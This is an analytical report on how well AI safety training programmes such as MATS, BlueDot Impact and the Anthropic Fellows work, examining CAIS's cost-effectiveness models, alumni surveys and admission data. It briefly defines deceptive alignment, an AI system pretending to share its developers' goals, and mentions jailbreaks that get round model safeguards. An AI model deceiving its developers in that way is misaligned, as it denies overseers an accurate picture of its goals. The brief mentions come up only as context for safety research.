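CAIS published totals for each stage of the calculation, and dividing one stage by another gives the averages behind them. The competition had about 200 entrants. Many were engineers, who count for a tenth of a scientist, so the 200 were equivalent to about 75 scientists. Academics' research gained 0.1 in relevance, but CAIS assumed that engineers would go back to their old work, which probably explains why the average gain was about 0.08. After the time discount and the smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, 60 years of research are worth about 4.3 years today:

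75 × 0.08 × 4.3 ≈ 26 QARYs

At a cost of $65,000, that is about 400 per million dollars (CAIS has 390, from unrounded figures).

The least certain inputs are the 2% shift in later research, which is a guess about people's behaviour, and the 20% discount, which is a judgement about the value of research. The next table scales CAIS's result for other values of both.

| Share of later research that shifts | 30% discount | 20% discount | 10% discount |
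|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 2% | 16 | **26** | 55 |
| 10% | 81 | 130 | 275 |

The highest figure is about 170 times the lowest. The figures in the 10% column are probably a little too high, because departures from the field matter more when later years count for more.

At CAIS's discount rate, the competition is better value than a scientist's salary only if the shift is larger than about 0.9%. Among 200 entrants, the difference between 0.9% and 2% is about two people changing topic. These would be hard to tell apart even with a careful follow-up of every entrant, so evidence from one competition could hardly show whether it was worth the money.

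The relevance weights make the estimates more uncertain. CAIS said that two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated value by a factor of about 1,000. Someone who thinks Trojan research is no more useful than adversarial robustness research would put the competition's benefit at less than a tenth of the original estimate.

### Why research today counts for more

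With a 20% annual discount, a year of research counts for about a third (0.8^5) as much if it happens five years from now as it would today, and about a tenth as much if it happens ten years from now. Sixty years of research add up to about 4.5 years at today's value, and two-thirds of that total comes from the first five years.

CAIS based the rate on how research topics grow. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so a researcher who joins a field of three has much more influence on it than one who joins a field of 300. CAIS suggested that if mechanistic interpretability had begun a year earlier, the field might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. It also considered 30% plausible, and noted that an earlier arrival of very powerful AI would justify a higher rate.

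Others might prefer to wait, because the most useful safety research may need more advanced models and better concepts than anyone has yet. In CAIS's example, an undergraduate entering her third year might finish a PhD in eight years. At CAIS's rate, one year of research today is worth six of hers. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year would value a year today at 0.23 of hers.

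The growth argument works best for a new topic and gets weaker as the topic matures. No field grows by 20% a year for six decades, so a constant rate is hard to defend for the later part of a career, but this matters little because the first ten years contain almost 90% of the total weight. Using the same rate for every topic is a bigger problem, because one more early researcher makes less difference to an established topic.

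The discount rate affects how programmes rank as well as their estimated value. A high rate favours events for professionals, who can change their research soon, over programmes for teenagers. Among the student programmes, the university group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

CAIS's model also limits how much one recruit can be worth. In the discussion of Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the evaluator compared the camp with the CAIS programmes. He assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would produce ten QARYs, or 333 per million dollars, close to CAIS's figure for undergraduate stipends. But in CAIS's model, an average scientist who starts full-time work on adversarial robustness today can produce at most about 4.5 QARYs in a lifetime. That would limit the camp to about 150 QARYs per million dollars, unless its recruits were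 unusually able or chose more relevant topics.

### The gap between scientists and PhD students

The baselines in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* confused readers. One couldn't see how paying a scientist for a year could produce 84 years of research. The modellers replied that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with ten times the relevance, so one year counts as 100. Discounting within the year reduces this to about 90, and a small productivity adjustment brings it to 84.

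Another reader asked why the figure for five years of a PhD student, 8.7, was so much lower. The modellers gave a rough calculation:

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5

The factors after the 100 are the student's productivity, the PhD student's weight, the number of years and the average discount. The modellers said that correcting the rough inputs would bring the total down to about the published figure. However, the average discount over five years at CAIS's rate is 0.6, and using that instead of 0.5 would raise the total to 15. The full model must therefore include a larger reduction elsewhere, perhaps for low productivity in the first years of the PhD.

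Most of the gap comes from valuing an hour of a PhD student's research at a tenth of a scientist's. The modellers argued that few people become scientists, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD. But citations build up over a career, so part of that difference is due to age. It is weak evidence of how much a good student and a good scientist each produce in the same year.

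Which baseline is more cost-effective depends on the weight given to the student's research time. If an hour of a PhD student's research were worth half an hour of a scientist's, the five-year grant would produce about 43 QARYs, or 174 per million dollars, roughly equal to the scientist's 170. A funder choosing between scholarships and salaries would want better evidence for this weight than a citation count.

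One reader searched the published code for the factor that makes the baseline researchers ten times as able, but found every ability setting equal to one. The total of 84 can't be reached without that factor, so it must enter the calculation somewhere else. Even so, publishing the code lets outsiders raise questions like this, which they can't do with most programmes' claims about their impact.

### How much can a party change?

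The social drew more scepticism than the other professional events. A reader who ran the code found that, in the model, the social raised the relevance of attendees' later research by 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257, and produced about half a QARY per person. He thought this was a surprisingly large effect for a party. He also noticed that one step divided the total effect among 400 attendees while another assumed an average of about 312, so one of the figures was probably wrong.

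Someone else asked where the estimates of changed research came from. The modellers said they had taken the organisers' beliefs about participants and weighted them by CAIS's view of each topic. They added that these estimates had little effect on the comparison between the workshop, the social and the prize, because the assumed changes in relevance differed by only a factor of two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the average weight of the participants by a factor of about seven.

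The reader wasn't convinced. If workshops changed 100 times as many people's research as socials did, or the other way round, the ranking would depend on that difference. The modellers' reply shows that the ranking is stable if their guesses about the two events are wrong by the same proportion. But workshops involve hours of talks while socials involve drinks and conversation, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error in both.

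### Which numbers CAIS measured

CAIS knew its own programmes' costs directly and had rough estimates of attendance. Most other inputs were opinions, which *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* describes as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought".

| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Cost | Budgets, mostly for programmes CAIS had run |
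| Attendance | Rough estimates |
| Students' chances of a research career | Survey of practitioners, adjusted by CAIS |
| Topics before and after the programme | Practitioners' beliefs, adjusted by CAIS |
| Worth of each topic and type of researcher | CAIS's judgement |
| Discount rate | CAIS's judgement |

The Atlas figures are the least reliable, because the organisers were too busy to supply estimates and CAIS made its own. CAIS leaned towards optimism where it was unsure, yet Atlas still came last, which makes that ranking somewhat more believable.

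CAIS also tested the student results by changing the gap between the weights given to scientists and other researchers by a factor of about three, non-labour fixed costs by the same factor, and job prospects by about a third. It called the results "surprisingly stable" because only the change in weights altered any programme's result by a factor of three or more, and only for the student group. But these inputs were less contentious than the effect on people's choice of topic, which CAIS tested separately and which can change the results by a factor of a thousand.

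The models are most useful for deciding which data to collect. Better cost and attendance figures would barely change the results. CAIS recommended a before-and-after comparison with a control group, which would replace the weakest input. One reader asked CAIS which numbers came from programme evidence and which from its own views, and whether the results had changed its spending. The answer to the second question would be a good test of the models' value to CAIS.

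### Harm and influence outside research

A QARY counts work of little relevance to safety as zero, never as a negative amount, so it leaves out any harm done by people who enter through safety programmes and go on to make AI more capable. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a commenter from MATS said that about eight of its alumni were in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. He thought that one extra safety researcher could offset 10 to 100 extra capabilities researchers. If the number were 10, the harm would cancel just over 1% of the benefit. If one safety researcher offset only one capabilities researcher, it would cancel about 12%.

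These averages leave out rare and very large effects. Another commenter argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was loosely a result of early field-building, and that if so, field-building may have done more harm than good so far. The post's author replied that anyone who counts the companies should also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risk, because without it the world would face the same technology less prepared. Adding up individual careers can't settle this disagreement, because it is about a handful of events.

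QARYs also give no value to politicians, officials or writers. One commenter said that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and more through helping others understand the situation. If that is right, funders could use the models to rank research programmes perfectly and still fund the wrong kind of programme.

### If AI systems do the research

The CAIS models date from 2023 and assume that people will do safety research for decades. In the same discussion, one commenter guessed that about half of the people starting in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. He said he would already put less effort into attracting complete beginners. Others replied that the strongest newcomers will use AI to learn faster, and that policy and communication work depends less on research skill.

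The formula can include automation as a year after which human research stops being useful. If that year is five years away, an established researcher who changes topic today keeps about two-thirds of the value CAIS assigned, because the discount had already made later years nearly worthless. A student who starts full-time research in two years keeps about half, and one who first needs six years of study contributes nothing. Automation, like a higher discount rate, therefore strengthens the case for events aimed at professionals and weakens it for programmes aimed at teenagers.

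The post's author agreed that short timelines count against work with high-school students, but said that many people, including some undergraduates, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

Automation could also make trained people more valuable for a time. If one researcher can direct dozens of AI agents, her productivity could rise far above the formula's career peak of 1, and choosing the right question would matter more than carrying out the experiments. The commenter who worried about beginners doubted that this would help them for long, because he expected that AI would soon be able to manage the agents at least as well as a person without much background in safety.

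## Surveys of people who went through the programmes

CAIS had to guess what people would do after its programmes, but several organisers of fellowships and courses have surveyed their alumni. Most of the alumni who reply work in AI safety and think the programme helped. It is harder to know whether the same is true of those who don't reply, or what any of the alumni would have done without the programme.

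### How a mentored fellowship works

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for a full-time project. The summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online. MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy. Those who pass this stage then apply to "streams", each of which follows the research agenda of one or more mentors. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and overcome obstacles. Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

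Fellows therefore choose a research direction before they arrive, from those the mentors offer. MATS can influence these options through its choice of mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 mentored. Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, wrote in the comments on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, that mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and that MATS picks some mentors each round for the sake of diversity.

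Other programmes take less time or serve a single employer. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches part-time, remote participants with mentors. AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together in project teams. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which groups of about eight people discuss the week's reading with a facilitator. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its own researchers propose the projects. Figures in the table are for 2026 unless marked otherwise.

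| Programme | Length | Money | Selectivity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time | $15,000 stipend, $12,000 compute | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants | About 120 fellows in summer |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend, about $15,000 of compute a month | – | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | – | 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five (autumn 2025) | Over 130 projects in spring |
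| AI Safety Camp | – | $60,000 to $300,000 a year to run | – | 130 participants, 26 projects (about 2024) |
| BlueDot Impact courses | 25 to 40 hours | Free to students; cost £440 each to run in 2022 | 342 offers to 450 applicants (2022) | Over 10,000 alumni in total |

An Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 of compute over four months, five times what MATS offered for summer 2026. MATS has since doubled that budget to $2,000 a week, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

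Selectivity matters when comparing the programmes' results. MATS makes offers to about one applicant in 18, while BlueDot Impact accepted three in four in 2022. Even if neither programme had any effect, a far larger share of MATS alumni would probably end up in AI safety.

### What MATS alumni reported

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be a choice or a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants.

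In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong, a discussion website that hosts a lot of informal safety research. MATS reports that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is presumably 78% of those who had published, which would be about half of all respondents. The figure is also hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and an alumnus who had no idea could reasonably have answered "possibly".

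The effects on speed and quality were smaller. Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% thought it had made the publication much better. When people ask what difference MATS makes, Kidd cites the figures on timing and on publications that might not have happened without it. But he says its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, so he doesn't expect every fellow to owe their career to the programme.

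Thomas-Walters thinks the most important result may be that 30% of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects fellows and reporting that as the programme's effect.

That is possible, but a fellow might also work unpaid because good mentors are hard to find. Of the alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The 30% may still have needed the rest of the programme, even though they did not need the stipend.

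### What they would have researched otherwise

The published results don't include a question about what alumni would have researched without MATS. The evidence on research direction comes from individual stories, some of them quite specific.

Thomas Larsen, a MATS fellow in 2022, says on the programme's website that without it he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents can reason with incomplete models of the world. He had chosen it because he liked maths, and had no view about which parts of alignment were important. He was already interested in safety, so MATS seems to have changed his research direction without adding him to the field.

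Marius Hobbhahn is a similar case. He had a grant for safety research in 2022, before he joined MATS, according to career stories that Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected for the post that made the multiplier argument. After MATS, he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. Nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research. He says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the programme let Apollo's founders get to know each other and see each other's research before they committed to anything.

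Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, makes a more modest claim. He thinks something like its agenda, developmental interpretability, would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. The agenda studies how the internal structure of a neural network forms during training.

Less prominent alumni also reported changes. One took an idea from MATS back to Imperial College London and was trying to turn it into a PhD project. Another got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser planned to teach a course on safety. A third said that without MATS they would probably have spent more time on coding and later on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, and they weren't sure MATS had been a better use of the time.

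These accounts show that a fellowship can change what people research, but not how often it does. MATS chose which accounts to publish, and founders of successful organisations are more likely than most to be asked for one.

### The alumni who did not reply

A response rate of 46% means that MATS had about 157 alumni at the time and heard nothing from 85 of them. About 56 of the 72 respondents worked on alignment. If x is the share of non-respondents who did so too, the share of all alumni was

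0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × x ≈ 0.36 + 0.54x

| Non-respondents working on alignment | All alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

So the replies alone are consistent with anything from 36% to 90%. The true figure was probably well inside that range. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form about alignment careers, which would make 78% too high, but people with demanding safety jobs also ignore surveys, which would make it too low.

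Checking public profiles can narrow the range without more replies. In a comment under the results, MATS said that alumni's employers were usually public and that it was looking them up. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, written from outside MATS, does this for a larger group of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and finds that around 80% are still in AI safety. Clay calls the result preliminary, and his sample includes current fellows, who are in AI safety by definition. The result still makes the lower end of the range for MATS look unlikely.

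### Later claims about the same fellowship

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. A longer version of the advertisement restricts the claim to people who graduated before 2025. By September 2026, the figure on the MATS website was 75%, out of 631 participants since late 2021. It may be lower only because it includes recent graduates who are still looking for work. The category has also widened since the 2024 survey, from alignment to "alignment, transparency, and security".

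MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. The analysis gives no response rate. It describes the respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the analysis, skills mattered less than contacts and credentials. But skills were the most common single answer, although the other three together got more than twice as many mentions. The distinction matters because better skills can improve research, whereas a reference may mainly help one person win a job over another applicant.

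MATS publishes more than most programmes. Of the 17 programmes in the Thomas-Walters audit, only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had a comparison group. LASR Labs, a London research programme, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but the figure appears only in recruitment posts. BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of a course, but doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the figure. ML4Good, which runs short courses, published its own assessment after reading the audit, and says the assessment includes a response rate and an attempt to extrapolate to non-respondents.

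Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS and never published them. If so, the main funder may have better evidence than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Counting who entered the field

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is one of the more informative records, because it covers all 342 people who got a place on the course and doesn't depend entirely on survey replies. It compares what they said in their applications with what they were doing about two years later. Staff searched online profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and sent out a survey in January 2024.

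They judged that 18 people (5%) were working on AI safety when they got their place and that 123 (37%) were later doing so more or less full-time, an increase of 105. Of these 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or made no plans. BlueDot Impact believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner and do them better.

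The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Both could be good value, but the first figure includes many people who were already on their way into the field.

Even the figure of 20 is uncertain, because ChatGPT came out later that year and some people with no plans in January 2022 would have become interested in AI safety on their own. BlueDot Impact also had no reliable attendance records for 2022, so a few of the 123 may have accepted a place and hardly attended. But some of the 85 may have had only vague intentions that they would not have acted on without the course. The staff read each person's plans from before and after the course, which makes their estimate more careful than a simple before-and-after count, but it is still the organiser's own judgement.

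AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside evaluation from Arb Research, and a preliminary estimate of the cost was $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher. According to the evaluation, the camp attracts people who are already interested, so those who seem to move into the field through the camp may not have needed it. Holton, the evaluator, trusted the data on the fourth to sixth camps more than the data on earlier ones. The early camps met in person when few people had heard of AI safety, so they probably attracted especially committed participants.

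Holton later cut his estimate from 333 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars to about 75, to allow for CAIS's discount rate. He added that a three-year delay before a newcomer starts research would halve the new figure.

According to Thomas-Walters, only the camp, of the 17 programmes, has commissioned and published a full external assessment. Kidd suspects that it did so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. If he is right, funders' behaviour explains the lack of such assessments elsewhere as much as organisers' choices do.

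The same person can also appear in several programmes' results. Holton sees MATS as the next step for many people who have been through the camp. In Clay's data, 139 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If someone takes a BlueDot Impact course, joins the camp, goes on to MATS and gets a job, all three organisers can count that job, and adding up their claims would count one new researcher three times.

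### Asking the field what influenced it

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey covered people who had already shown an interest in reducing catastrophic risks. Asya describes them as people working on such risks, or relatively likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

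| Influence | Named by | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact's online course, under its earlier name | 2% | 5 |

The survey's open-ended question is a strength. Some people answered "my partner" or "curiosity", so it is notable that so many named a university group. But the survey only reached people who were in the field or close to it, so it can't show how many others went to the same groups and then did something else.

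Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 students might have entered the field, 400 did, and a quarter of those 400 had been to a university group. Whether the groups look effective depends on how many of the other 99,600 students had also been to one.

| Students who went to a group | Group members who entered | Others who entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100, or 2% | 300 of 95,000, or 0.3% |
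| 25,000 | 100, or 0.4% | 300 of 75,000, or 0.4% |

Group members were about six times as likely as other students to enter the field in the first case, and no more likely in the second. A survey of the 400 would give the same 25% in both cases. Even the sixfold difference would be partly due to who joins such groups.

Respondents in the real survey said that a group had influenced them, which is better evidence of its effect than attendance alone. But someone who found a group dull or off-putting and took up another career would never have received the questionnaire. At least one respondent to MATS's own survey said that the programme had made them feel out of place and slowed their involvement in AI safety.

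The same sampling problem makes the low figure for MATS hard to interpret. Only about 157 people had completed the programme by the end of summer 2023, and many respondents had started their careers before it existed. To judge MATS from this survey, one would need to know how many of the 329 respondents had been fellows. Six people naming it would be impressive if only eight respondents had been fellows.

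MATS also comes later in a career than most of the influences near the top. Larsen and Hobbhahn were already interested in safety when they applied. An open-ended question about how people reached their current careers favours whatever first interested them, and may miss a programme that later changed their research direction.

### Do fellowships supply AI companies?

Some critics say that safety fellowships train staff for the companies whose technology raises safety concerns. One complaint is that alumni go on to make AI more capable. Another is that they take any job at a company like Anthropic, even on a safety team, since safety work can also help the company sell its models. Placement data are more useful for assessing the first complaint, but the estimates differ.

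| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | Respondents in capabilities work | 1.4% (1 of 72) |
| The same, with two late replies | Respondents in capabilities work | 4.1% (3 of 74) |
| MATS's ratio of eight safety roles to one capabilities role | Alumni in capabilities work, if 80% are in safety | About 10% |

MATS first reported 7% from the 2024 survey, then corrected it to 1.4% because two of the five people counted had not completed any of the first four programmes and two others had replied too late for the published statistics. MATS quotes how the three who had completed one of those programmes described their work. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, although one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety, which few critics would object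 to.

The 1.4% figure is also weak evidence because it represents one person. If 17% of the non-respondents had been in capabilities work, the share among all alumni would have been about 10%. Alumni in capabilities work might well have been reluctant to report it to a safety programme.

None of these figures can be used to assess the second complaint. MATS says that alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally chose the alignment category, so the 78% includes them, but MATS gives no separate count of them. Its analysis of the 2025 survey has a "frontier lab" column containing 50% to 100% of each cohort. The same table puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the summary below it gives 50% to 80% or more. An employer like Anthropic could count as both a frontier lab and an AI safety organisation, but the figures are too inconsistent to use.

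The Anthropic Fellows programme is the clearest case of a fellowship that supplies a company with staff. It began in 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and its stated aim was to widen the pool of safety researchers. Anthropic says that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It says that many others do safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. The programme also lets the company work with fellows for four months before deciding whether to hire them.

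The programme also shapes research direction more openly than MATS does. Anthropic's researchers pitch the projects, and fellows work on what the company calls some of its highest-priority safety questions. Some results are useful to outsiders, such as an open-source tool for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Others help Anthropic directly. One fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, based on only a few examples. Anthropic calls this a key part of the protections it used when it released more capable models. Someone who thinks those models should not have been released could see the project as harmful because it helped Anthropic release them, while Anthropic would say it made them safer.

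The organisers' main reply is that safety roles outnumber capabilities roles by eight to one. Kidd also argues that the best applicants would take a job at a safety organisation if they had an offer, since MATS pays less and has less prestige. Many fellows therefore presumably lacked such an offer when they joined, and some might otherwise have gone into ordinary AI jobs. Kidd says that many alumni would not have been hired without MATS, and gives the example of Sara Price, who works at Anthropic. Whether her hiring counts for or against MATS depends on one's view of Anthropic.

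Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Organisers therefore can't assume that every alumnus on a safety team is an extra safety researcher. The same reasoning applies to harm. If Anthropic could easily have filled its pretraining jobs with other engineers, the alumni who took them did little damage.

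Safety jobs may once have been harder to fill because fewer people had the background for them, but that is changing quickly. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of experienced mentors and managers. Hiring managers usually know who came second for a job, which former fellows can't tell, but of the organisations Thomas-Walters looked at, only 80,000 Hours came close to asking them. It reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

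## Comparison groups, in AI safety and in other sciences

The applicants a selective fellowship rejects are a possible comparison group. They wanted the same training at the same time as the fellows, so their later careers are a far better guide to what the fellows would have done otherwise than the careers of students who never applied. In Ruth's case, the fellowship could look up the applicant ranked just below her. If that person was also doing safety research two years later, the fellowship may have made less difference to Ruth than its records suggest.

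No AI safety programme appears to have published a follow-up of this kind, although all 17 in Thomas-Walters's audit score their applicants and have their contact details. ML4Good responded that it would aim to publish a comparison for its next cohort.

### Lotteries, cut-offs and waiting lists

A lottery gives the clearest comparison. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 200 applicants it would be happy to take. If it chooses 100 at random, the two groups will differ only by chance at the start, and any later gap too big to be chance is the programme's effect. A commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS do this for one round. Kidd replied that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so even a slightly worse cohort could be a serious loss. He added that MATS cannot make its volunteer mentors take fellows they don't want. Both objections are weaker if the lottery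 covers only applicants whom a mentor can barely tell apart.

Another kind of lottery would test the effect on research direction without denying anyone a place. When two mentors with different agendas want the same applicant, and the applicant would be happy with either, MATS could toss a coin. If, two years later, fellows were more likely to be working on their assigned mentor's topic than on the other mentor's, the fellowship would have changed what they studied.

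Thomas-Walters prefers a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it. If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, an applicant with 71 is probably about as good as one with 69, so the programme probably caused any sudden jump in outcomes at 70. This works best when scores are rough. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and reassessed them some time later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had initially rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

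Such a study could use old application scores and public career records, without changing who is admitted. Thomas-Walters would count who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Programmes collected the scores for another purpose, so they would need applicants' consent or some other legal basis to use them. They should also publish their analysis plan in advance. Otherwise a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was favourable.

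Applicants on a waiting list can also serve as a comparison group, though a cruder one. The programme judged them good enough to admit, so they resemble the fellows more than most rejected applicants do, but it still ranked them lower. Some will also get in when others decline. To avoid a new selection effect, the analysis has to keep everyone in their original group, including those who decline a place and those admitted later.

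Comparisons that use cut-offs or waiting lists only measure the effect on borderline applicants. Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that a course for 15 people is mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 together and have no close equivalent among rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters answered a similar objection by pointing out that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, since a small boost to an exceptional researcher might be worth more than an average researcher's whole career. A borderline comparison can help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

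### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

The most detailed data on applicants come from an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions (2026), dated 10 May, which also contains the 2025 alumni survey. It uses application scores and mentors' ratings and recommends changes for the next round, so it very probably came from someone with access to MATS's internal records. Its figures fit the public ones. For example, it lists 87 fellows in the ninth cohort, the same number as MATS (2026) gave in its announcement. Dividing the 98 fellows that MATS (2025) reported for the eighth cohort by the analysis's 1,454 completed applications gives 6.7%, close to the 7% that Kidd has quoted. The analysis's written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, and where they do, the figures below come from the tables.

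Besides making about 120 offers to the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on a waiting list. A language model screened the applications and then graded those that passed. For empirical research, a track that 1,683 applicants chose, the overall score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

High scorers could then apply to individual streams, which ranked the applicants they wanted.

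When scoring applicants, MATS first multiplied the research-skills score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they had chosen, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants both have 3 out of 4 for everything, the one with directly relevant experience scores 3, while the one from a distant area scores 2.4, just below the average for applicants who reached the streams. This rule probably helps mentors find people who can start quickly, but it also favours people who already do similar research, whose direction the fellowship is least likely to change.

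The next table shows what happened to applicants on the empirical track. It comes from *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one part of the analysis.

| Overall score | Applied to streams | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | Nearly 100% | 29% |

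According to the text beside this table, the lowest three-fifths "essentially never" reached the streams, but about a quarter of them did. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes that MATS had for people who missed the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore a poor place for a regression discontinuity. Applicants in the fourth fifth were only about five percentage points more likely to be ranked than those in the middle fifth. If the fellowship made each fellow 20 percentage points more likely to have a safety career, a five-point rise in the chance of a place would raise the share of applicants with safety careers by one point, which would be almost impossible to detect.

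Comparing people with offers to people on the waiting list is more promising, because many strong applicants miss out at the last stage. In random pairs of applicants who reached the streams, one ranked by a stream and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score only 68% of the time. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd said that many of the people it rejected were very proficient and that some already had experience in AI safety research.

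### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

In earlier rounds, applicants also took a standard coding test. The table combines results from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* and *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. Mentors rated fellows out of 10.

| Cohort | Coding test as a predictor of admission | Correlation of coding test with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings that applications explained | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
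|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | – | – | – | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7th | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8th (summer 2025) | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9th (winter 2026) | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% | 7.52 | 40% |

The first column of results gives the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got in had a better coding score than one who didn't, so 0.5 would mean that coding scores didn't predict admission. The correlations with mentors' ratings are close to zero, but with only 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, each could easily be off by 0.2.

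The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. That may be sensible, but the result doesn't show that coding ability is useless to a fellow. Only people who got in have mentors' ratings, and most of them had good coding scores, so there was little variation in scores to compare with the ratings. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes a student effective altruism group with the same problem. In two of its five rounds, the group had interviewed about 40 people and admitted around 15, and it agreed that this could have hidden a real relationship. It later admitted everyone it interviewed, which allows a fairer test. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, found no correlation between selection factors and the later performance of emergency doctors at five training programmes, but it too could cover only people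 who had been admitted.

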